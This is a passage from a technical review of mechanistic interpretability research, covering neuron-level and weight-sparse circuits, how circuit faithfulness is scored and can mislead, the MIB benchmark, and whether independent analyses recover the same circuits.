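Neurons need no second network, so a neuron circuit has no error terms from an imperfect copy. Ameisen and colleagues had found earlier that transcoder features substantially outperformed neurons on all their measures. But in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of SAE features. They showed that about 100 neurons were enough to control subject–verb agreement, and also found a neuron circuit for the city, state and capital task.

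In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that superposition had been the wrong explanation. *Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-authored, had presented a car feature that seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. It assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this combination, but Cammarata now reports that none do. Architecture also mattered. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% in a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data.

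Cammarata treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B as separate "poles". By a preliminary estimate, about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many apparent mixtures look like gradual extensions of one job. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone else might count that as two jobs, and Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on such decisions and on the threshold below which activations are ignored.

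Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published more systematic evidence in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Like Cammarata, they work at the interpretability company Goodfire. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token to a few of its many small MLP blocks, called experts. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were polysemantic.

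They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. This test was easy because the comparison passages were random text, which even a vague description would usually rule out. In a harder test, the model had to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Substituting the simulated values for the ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

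*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons write to the residual stream instead of what activates them. Each neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector, and the study, done in Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it promotes "John", which an automated description of its inputs does not mention. This is perhaps the most useful of the new findings for circuit analysis, since an edge depends on what the earlier neuron writes.

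Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though most of them represented concepts related to the fact. A neuron circuit may therefore be interpretable even if it is large.

The size of these circuits is the main reason for doubt. In inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the test was how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number:

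| Gemma 3 model | Share of neurons kept | Neurons kept per token |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest (270 million parameters) | 37.9% | About 14,000 |
| Largest (27 billion parameters) | 21.5% | About 286,000 |

The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token. Comparing this number with the count of active neurons favors features, because the features left much of the computation in error terms, but a person would still have far more neurons to read.

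Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2% also left out an expert that processes every token. inneratom-ai found that the same model needs 12% of its active neurons, instead of 7.8%, when that expert is included and all the neurons are ranked together. The router may also account for some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked highly selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens they received. Nobody has reported the same check for the Goodfire model, whose router sorts tokens less by their identity.

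*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a different objection, about the choice of prompts. One purpose of this research is to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where weak activations that hardly affect the loss on ordinary text could still matter.

The evidence makes neurons a reasonable first choice of unit, especially for a model without a trained transcoder, but it does not yet show that one can read a whole computation from them. Neurons have already been of some practical use. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, though they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

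### Training a model to have small circuits

All of this work analyzes existing models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained models that should be easier to take apart. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to few others.

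The nodes of their circuits are individual neurons, channels within attention heads, and reads from and writes to the residual stream. Every non-zero weight is an edge. They trained the models on Python code and, for each of 20 simple tasks, searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task, replacing all other nodes with their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same training loss.

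The simplest circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a string with the matching quotation mark. One neuron in the first MLP block detects any opening quote, while another has a positive activation for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote. A head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string. If the nodes were whole components, the circuit would consist of one MLP block and one head.

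Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. The same two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. It did, and dense models of similar ability failed in the same way. A correct prediction about how the intact model handles new inputs is much better evidence for an explanation than the small size of the circuit.

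Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making the weights sparser while keeping the total number of parameters fixed gives smaller circuits but a less capable model. Wider models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they consider it unlikely that sparse models will ever match the ability of frontier models.

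Researchers hope to use sparse models to explain dense ones. In early experiments, they trained a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. When they changed the sparse model's signal for quote type (single or double) and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

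A search can also find a small, accurate circuit for a nonsense task. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from Anthropic's fellowship programme, confirmed on three English-language tasks that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. It then ran the same search on a task in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she" correctly. Some nodes also changed roles, including one that responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

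These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. The replication set removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but its author suspects that using their average values, as Gao and colleagues did, would have been more faithful. With averages, the circuit for choosing a pronoun needed around 100 nodes. A commenter on the replication explained that a search that is free to delete almost everything can pick deletions whose effects cancel in a way that produces the right answer. The suggested remedy is to delete random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to make the circuit fail, and to accept the circuit only if it keeps working.

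## Measuring whether a circuit reproduces the model

Researchers usually accept a circuit because it has a good faithfulness score, even though a search can find a small, accurate circuit for a nonsense task. The score depends on the circuit, but also on what replaces the rest of the model, which connections the replacement cuts, and how researchers average over prompts. Two careful teams can therefore give the same circuit very different scores.

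### The formula and what an average hides

Let $M$ be the task metric, such as the logit difference. The usual score compares three runs, one with the circuit alone, one with the full model, and one with everything corrupted:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}}{M_{\text{full}} - M_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

If the logit difference is 3 for the circuit, 4 for the full model and −1 for the corrupted model, the score is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Wang and colleagues' 87% for the IOI circuit comes from a simpler ratio that leaves out the corrupted model, which would give 3/4 = 0.75 here.

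The corrupted run matters most when the corrupted prompt has its own correct answer. Suppose exchanging the names changes the full model's logit difference from 4 to −4. A circuit with no preference between the names then scores (0 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.5, which could be misread as reproducing half of the behaviour.

An average can hide worse errors on individual prompts. For example, if the full model gives 4 and the corrupted model gives −1 on each of two prompts, a circuit that gives 7 on the first and −1 on the second scores 1.6 and 0.0. These scores also average 0.8, but the circuit doesn't behave like the model on either prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this problem in the IOI circuit, which matches GPT-2 small fairly well on average but not on many individual prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up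 to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

### Scores far above 1

A circuit that leaves out components that lower the correct answer's logit, such as the negative name movers, can score above 1. A score of 1.3 is as far from matching the model as a score of 0.7.

Scores of 20 or 80 usually have a different cause. Wu and colleagues, who introduced CEAP, measured the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 on single prompts. For one subject–verb agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, this distance was 0.27 with 31 edges and shot up to around 80 when they allowed more edges. They found that extreme values usually occur on prompts where the full model hardly responds to the difference between clean and corrupted text, so the denominator is close to zero. An invented example shows the effect:

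| | Full model's change | Circuit's change | Gap | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 11 |
| Prompt 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The circuit misses by the same amount on both prompts, and the first looks much worse only because of the division. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, the prompts with the worst ratios tended to have smaller gaps between the circuit and the model. Their explanation is that when the model's response gets stronger, the important edges contribute much more and the minor ones only slightly more. The edges left out of the circuit therefore account for a larger share of the total on prompts with a weak response.

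They recommend adding up the changes over all prompts before dividing, instead of averaging the ratios. In the example, averaging the ratios gives 5.95, while dividing the sums gives 5.05/5.05, a perfect score, but only because the two errors cancel. Dividing the sums is still the better default, but the typical gap on a single prompt is worth reporting too. Wu and colleagues call the variation between prompts largely benign. This seems right for the extreme scores, which come from small denominators, but small denominators can't explain why a circuit scores 1.6 and 0.0 on two prompts where the model responds strongly.

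### Cutting components or cutting edges

Testing a circuit also requires choosing whether to ablate components or edges. A source-level test ablates only the components outside the circuit. An edge-level test replaces the value on every edge outside the circuit, so a component inside it can send its clean output to one downstream component and a corrupted output to another.

Suppose a circuit includes the edge from duplicate-token head 0.1 to S-inhibition head 8.6, but no other edge out of 0.1. In a source-level test, the clean output of 0.1 stays in the residual stream, where every other component in the circuit can read it, so the test covers a larger circuit than the one the researcher described. An edge-level test passes the clean output only to 8.6.

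Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of connections but tested it at source level. When Miller and colleagues retested it at edge level, it scored substantially higher. With the circuit's token positions taken into account, the median was well over 100%. They find this concerning because that version of the test comes closest to the original hypothesis. Other changes moved the score too:

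- Replacing averages with values from a single three-name sentence lowered it, though at edge level the difference was not statistically significant.
- Ignoring the circuit's token positions lowered it.
- Averaging over a larger set of three-name sentences raised it.
- Averaging the ratios instead of dividing the averages raised it substantially.
- Sentences that name the subject first scored higher than those that name the indirect object first.

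Depending on the method, the same circuit scored anywhere from below 0% to above 100%. Miller and colleagues describe a test by six choices, which also make a useful checklist for anyone who reports a score:

| Choice | Main options |
|---|---|
| Units in the graph | Heads and MLP blocks, with or without separate query, key and value inputs; neurons; features |
| What to cut | Components, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
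| Replacement | A value from another prompt, an average, zero, or a value computed from noisy embeddings |
| Token positions | All, or only those the circuit specifies |
| Direction | Corrupt a clean run, or restore clean values in a corrupted run |
| Where to intervene | On the circuit, or on everything outside it |

A comparison of seven earlier studies found that no two had used the same combination of these choices. Some combinations sound equivalent but are not. For example, restoring the circuit's clean values in a corrupted run can give a different result from corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run, because restoring whole components also lets the clean signal travel along edges that the circuit leaves out.

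The description of the circuit determines some of these choices. If the circuit is a list of edges, the test should cut edges. But there is often no right replacement value, because the choice helps define the task. An average over three-name sentences preserves the information in GPT-2 small that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zeros remove that information too, so the circuit must also include the mechanism for predicting that a name comes next.

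### Models whose circuits are known

Models compiled with Tracr let us check this argument because we know the programs they implement. One of them computes, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. An edge runs from the input to the attention head that does the counting, and the model uses only the token positions it carries. Because positions are the same in every prompt, replacing the edge's value with its value from another prompt doesn't affect the output, but setting it to zero breaks the model. Whether the edge belongs to the circuit therefore depends on the kind of ablation, even when the program is known.

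This explains an odd result in Conmy and colleagues' tests, where ACDC recovered two compiled circuits perfectly with zero ablation but did badly with corrupted values. Their answer key listed the edges that matter under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues rewrote the key for corrupted values and adapted two rival methods to work on edges, and all three methods then recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC's searches with corrupted values had been correct but were graded against the key for zero ablation.

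Compiled models are tiny and learn nothing from data. InterpBench, released in 2024, is a middle ground between compiled and ordinary models. It is a collection of small semi-synthetic transformers, each supplied with the circuit it is known to use. Even these circuits need careful description. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to run InterpBench's source-level circuits in an edge-level test. They had to keep 587 edges to reproduce the behaviour of a circuit whose diagram lists 30, because in the original test each retained component sends its output to every later one.

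### Testing a circuit like a statistical hypothesis

A faithfulness of 0.87 doesn't come with a standard for what is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced this judgement with three strict statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher than the other. A circuit fails if its chance of winning is clearly below 40% or above 60%.
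- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the scores of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To get a supply of useless edges, they add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of deleting an edge from those.

They applied the tests to two compiled circuits and four that researchers had found by hand:

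| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring, in a small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, in GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one that scored far above the model on half of the prompts and did nothing on the other half would pass. Failing the test is therefore not strong evidence against a circuit. The minimality failures are more informative, because Shi and colleagues could delete about half of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

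A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests when they produce no evidence against it, so it may pass only because a test is too weak to detect a real difference. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Shi and colleagues also compared the hand-found circuits with random ones, which is a much easier test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model. The induction and docstring circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of it. Ablating any of the four circuits did more damage than ablating a random circuit of the same size drawn from the rest of the model. But with corrupted values, ablating the IOI or Greater-Than circuit also did more damage than ablating the whole model, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. The researchers conclude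 that the effect of removing a circuit is not enough to judge it by. Still, these circuits are plainly not random subnetworks, even though they fall short of the ideal.

### A common benchmark, with two ways to win

Search methods can only be compared fairly if everyone uses the same settings. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, fixes these settings for twelve combinations of model and task. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method ranks the components or edges. The benchmark builds circuits from the top of the ranking at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model to all of it, and measures each circuit's faithfulness $f$.

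Two scores summarise the resulting curve, where $k$ is the share of the model that the circuit contains:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk .$$

A higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is better, while the best integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is 0. If a ranking produces circuits that score 1.5 for half of the circuit sizes and 0.5 for the other half, its CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match at every size, but its CMD is 0.5.

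*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, suggests CPR for finding circuits that make the model do well and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including its mistakes. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects to CMD because a method that correctly identifies components working against the answer will include them in the circuit, which lowers the circuit's faithfulness and worsens the method's CMD. This objection is fair for small circuits, where a strong negative head may be added before the heads it opposes, but weaker for larger circuits that contain both.

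Both scores give little weight to the small circuits that researchers most want. Circuit sizes between 50% and 100% of the model make up half of the area, while sizes up to 1% make up less than a hundredth. Arora and colleagues, who developed Matryoshka Attribution, point out that a random ranking gets a CPR of about 0.25 only because its faithfulness rises to 1 as the circuit grows to include the whole model.

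The ranking of methods depends on which score is used. Matryoshka Attribution ranked first on the official leaderboard in September 2026 for CPR on a secret test set, but circuits can score higher on CPR by overshooting the model. Its edge-level version beat the runner-up on every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%. On the public test set, however, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that a single untuned run of JuntaLearner had a better CMD than Matryoshka Attribution's released circuits. In January, Arora and colleagues had reported in their study of neuron circuits that relevance patching (RelP) had the best CMD on three Llama 3.1 tasks and the second-best on two others, but they compared it only with the benchmark's original results. CMD is the more sensible score for explaining a model, so the large lead in CPR is weak evidence of which method gives the best explanations.

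### When the better circuit gets the lower score

All these comparisons assume that a circuit with a higher faithfulness score reproduces the model better. Geng and colleagues tested this assumption in October 2026 by comparing pairs of circuits of exactly the same size, so that neither had the advantage of keeping more of the model.

They measured each circuit twice. Its faithfulness $F$ was the negative KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, averaged over 100 prompts, so higher is better. Its held-out behaviour $Q$ was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, right or wrong. (For Greater-Than, $Q$ counted valid year endings instead.) A pair of circuits, $B$ for better and $W$ for worse, is misranked when

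$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{but}\quad F(W) > F(B) .$$

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues took known circuits and swapped some of their parts, from a single component or edge up to three-quarters of the circuit, for parts from outside it. With values from other prompts as the replacement, misranking occurred on all fourteen tasks, affecting 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs on four language-model tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on ten InterpBench tasks. The experiment used no search method, so a better search could not have prevented these errors.

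They then ran four search methods 30 times on each task and compared the circuits each method returned. The fourth method, Edge-SP, learns a mask over the edges. The figures below cover the four language-model tasks: IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and acronyms.

| Method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in $Q$ when misranked |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
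| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are mostly small, so most of these mistakes are between circuits of nearly equal quality. In the first experiment, however, 333 of the 2,879 misrankings on the language-model tasks lost at least five points. Choosing at random would misrank about half of all untied pairs, so faithfulness is informative, but it is a poor guide for choosing the best of several similar circuits, which is how researchers often use it. Changing the metric did not help much. Across all four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%.

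Part of the disagreement may arise because one measure compares probabilities and the other compares answers. Suppose the model gives two names probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, one circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The first circuit has a KL divergence of about 0.0008 but the wrong answer, while the second has a divergence of about 0.49 and the right answer. The right answer counts in the second circuit's favour in $Q$, although the first is arguably the better copy. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ like this.

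They attribute this to context distortion, meaning that ablation changes the inputs to the parts that remain. A name mover in the IOI circuit computes its query from the whole residual stream at "to", including whatever the excluded components wrote there. If those contributions are replaced with ones from a sentence about other people, the head may attend to something else. A circuit can then score well because it still works on the altered inputs, even if another circuit reproduces the model's answers more often.

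To test this, they picked 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least 0.5 points in $Q$ and checked that the faithfulness score made the same mistake on both sets of prompts. They left the circuits unchanged but restored the intact model's signals on some of the excluded connections. They tried up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair and counted a repair only if it corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. This worked for 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 where the replacement values came from other prompts. For 60 pairs, they only had to restore about 5% of the groups of connections, typically the excluded inputs of a single component.

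The altered inputs can therefore determine which circuit ranks higher. The figure of 96 is harder to interpret, because 50 attempts might also overturn many correct rankings if the two scores are close. Restored signals can also give a circuit information it would not have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues present the procedure as a diagnosis rather than a new score.

Their measure $Q$ has the same weakness as $F$, the score they use it to check. To measure $Q$, they also replace everything outside the circuit with values from other prompts, so the retained parts again receive altered inputs. This matters most for the highest misranking rates, which came from computing $F$ with zeros. On Greater-Than, for example, using zeros misranked 53.4% of the edited pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points. These rates come from comparing zero ablation with ablation that uses values from other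 prompts, and Miller and colleagues' work gives good reason to expect the two to favour different circuits.

A high $Q$ doesn't show that a circuit is the real mechanism either. On nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found agreed with the model slightly more often, on average, than the circuit the model is known to use. Isolating a circuit without disturbing the inputs it depends on remains an open problem.

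### Running several checks at once

Until someone solves that problem, the practical answer is to run several different tests. Seth and colleagues designed the evaluation in CircuitKIT, released in July 2026, for this purpose. One call runs six diagnostics, and the library supplies matched baselines to compare the results with. They chose a panel over a single score because changing the ablation method can reverse the ranking of search methods. The evaluation stage is meant to establish three things:

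- whether the circuit is faithful to the model;
- whether it is stable;
- whether it is robust.

The library also saves the task, the model, the search algorithm and its settings with the scores, which makes it easier to repeat an analysis with one choice changed. The scores are for whole components or neurons, so a researcher making a claim about particular edges would still need a separate edge-level test.

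## Whether a second analysis finds the same circuit

A circuit with a good faithfulness score may still fail to reappear when someone else repeats the search. The second analyst may have drawn different prompts from the same templates or chosen different settings, or the model may contain several circuits that pass the tests equally well. Using more prompts reduces sampling noise, and shared standards would remove differences in settings, but neither helps if several circuits are equally valid.

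Researchers usually measure agreement by Jaccard overlap, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. This overlap drops quickly as the circuits share fewer edges. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have an overlap of 72/128, or 0.56.

### New prompts from the same distribution

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. For EAP scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

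Averaging over prompts reduces this noise, but the remaining noise can still determine which edges enter the circuit when their effects are close, as many are in a large graph. Suppose (with invented numbers) that only one of two edges can enter the circuit, that their true average effects are 1.00 and 1.05, and that each effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts. With 100 prompts and independent noise, the weaker edge is selected in about 24% of datasets, or about 36% if the standard deviation is 1.

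To see how much whole circuits change, Méloux and colleagues made 100 bootstrap datasets by randomly sampling the original prompts, so that some repeat and others are missing. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit with each dataset, on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561, compared with 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

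Oddly, resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than replacing them. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than to sampling noise, but a new dataset of the same size should contain just as much sampling noise as a resampled one. The mix of tasks may explain part of the gap for paraphrases, because they did not paraphrase the subject–verb agreement prompts. On average, the bootstrap circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts. Many were poor circuits, so the figure of 0.561 may overstate how much good circuits vary.

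Some of the instability comes from the scoring formula, since CEAP's circuits are at least as stable as EAP-IG's. Wu and colleagues drew four samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts per task and ran both methods on each sample, which gives six pairwise overlaps for every circuit size. They searched each template separately because changing the template changes the circuit. They also checked that CEAP's circuits were faithful, because a method that always returned the same edges would get a perfect overlap on any task.

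Unstable edges do not always affect a circuit's practical use. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations, from circuits of learned features in Gemma-2-2B. When it resampled the examples of sycophancy, the circuits had an edge overlap of 0.58, but the vectors were nearly parallel (cosine similarity 0.97) and reduced sycophancy by almost the same amount. Each vector averages over the features in the circuit, so it hardly depends on which edges connect them. The test used only two random seeds.

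### Different analytic settings

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would write the same explanation. He posed the question in the context of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. The preregistered study examined GPT-2 small on the IOI task. It varied the scoring method, the ablation, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the size threshold, the prompt variant and the random seed, using only options from published software.

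One scoring method crashed on every run, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement about which layers the behaviour mainly depends on and how widely it is spread. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour depends mainly on early layers and a widely distributed circuit. The next most common (28.5%) was that it depends mainly on late layers and a sparse circuit.

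The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs, but circuit size explains much of this:

| Comparison | Discovered circuits | Random circuits of matching sizes |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Same metric | 59.4% | – |
| Size left out of the statement | 57.3% | – |
| Same circuit size | 27.5% | 42.3% |
| Same size, and size left out of the statement | 27.1% | 38.2% |

Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones are clearly more stable than random ones, so the searches do find something about the model. Even then, analysts would disagree about which layers matter in 27.1% of pairs. Over all pairs, the discovered circuits look less stable than random ones because a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every component and always leads to the same statement.

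The median edge overlap was only 4%, but this partly reflects differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. A 10-edge circuit that lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one has an overlap of 0.1%. Based on the sizes Mahale lists, about 47% of pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, however well the searches agreed. The figure for statements at equal size is much better evidence of disagreement.

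Standardising the metric helped more than standardising any other setting, and standardising the seed, which selects the prompts, made almost no difference. The seed result is consistent with the bootstrap results, since many edges can change without changing a statement about layers. More than half of the surviving circuits came from a single metric, comprehensiveness, which almost never rejected a circuit, while the sufficiency metric rejected 78%. The study covers one model and one task. By August 2026, Mahale had registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not yet run it.

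### Several correct answers in one small network

Two analysts with unlimited prompts and the same settings could still find different circuits if more than one circuit meets the criteria for a valid explanation. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tests for it in networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

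Researchers studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computed the XOR of two inputs. They ran every subnetwork with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. Often more than one gate fits. For example, a neuron that adds its two inputs takes the value 0, 1 or 2. If we count any value above 0 as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, and if we count only 2, it is an AND gate. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations.

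They also started from algorithms and looked for them in the network. A network could compute XOR as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They tested both algorithms by intervening on the neurons and found perfect matches for each, with 159 ways in total to map the algorithms onto the network.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but no network had exactly one. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

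The count of circuits overstates how many are meaningfully different, because a perfect circuit with one harmless extra edge counts as a second circuit. Keeping only the smallest circuits would remove many of these near-duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that choosing by simplicity still did not leave a single explanation. Faithfulness scores are not a reliable way to choose between circuits in language models either, since Geng and colleagues found that the worse of two equally large circuits often scores higher.

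Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that lets them do so, even if a second analysis finds a different circuit. Physicists similarly use two different formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. Identifying which algorithm the network runs requires a stricter criterion.

### Different edges, same function

A transformer is too large for this kind of enumeration, but researchers can check whether circuits with different edges perform the same function. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. The prompt contains five words, then a target word, ten unrelated words, and the first five words again. The model has to produce the target. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by how often each word appears in the training data. Rare and common words are copied by the same rule, so any difference between the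 bands' circuits would be a difference in how the model applies it.

They ran ACDC three times on each band and on a control that samples words by their natural frequency, producing 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In every model, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, as one would expect if the model handled rare words separately. But the gap was tiny. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, so redrawing words from the same band changed the circuit almost as much as switching bands.

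The differences also had little effect on what the circuits could do. Edges that appeared for only one band could not do the task alone. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the edges shared by every condition, the gain in accuracy on the other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. The remaining advantage on their own band was no longer significant when the researchers replaced the ablated values with zeros or averages.

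They also intervened on the models without using any of the circuits, by replacing the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output then followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time. The rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band.

Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in models above 70 million parameters. Edges found in all five recovered only 14% to 71%. A source-level test would have hidden this failure. In the largest model, that test raised the accuracy of the edges found in all five conditions from about 12% to about 97%.

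As a positive control, to check that their search procedure could detect a difference between circuits, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt or use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating attention heads damaged copying but not use of the table, while ablating MLP blocks did the reverse. The search procedure then found clearly different circuits for the two rules, with an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

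The control shows that the method can detect a large difference that was deliberately built in. The method could still miss a subtler specialisation in a pretrained model, especially one that involves different token positions or different features inside a component. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement in the same five Pythia models gave similar results. Edges specific to one band again helped the other bands almost as much. However, circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, as they had been in the four larger models when the task was copying.

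### Interchangeable or unrelated?

Mahale reaches a different conclusion about function. If the searches were just returning different versions of one mechanism, their circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but some agreement happens by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}} .$$

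A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.015 overall and stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size, even though raw agreement reached 92%.

The same correction matters for the copying study. If two circuits are each right on a share $a$ of prompts and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on $a^2+(1-a)^2$ of the prompts. In the four larger Pythia models, the circuits' average accuracy ranged from 88% to 96%, so unrelated errors would produce agreement of about 79% to 92%. Bayat Makou and colleagues observed 78% to 93%. Their circuits may therefore make unrelated errors too, and the two studies may differ more in what they call interchangeable than in what they found.

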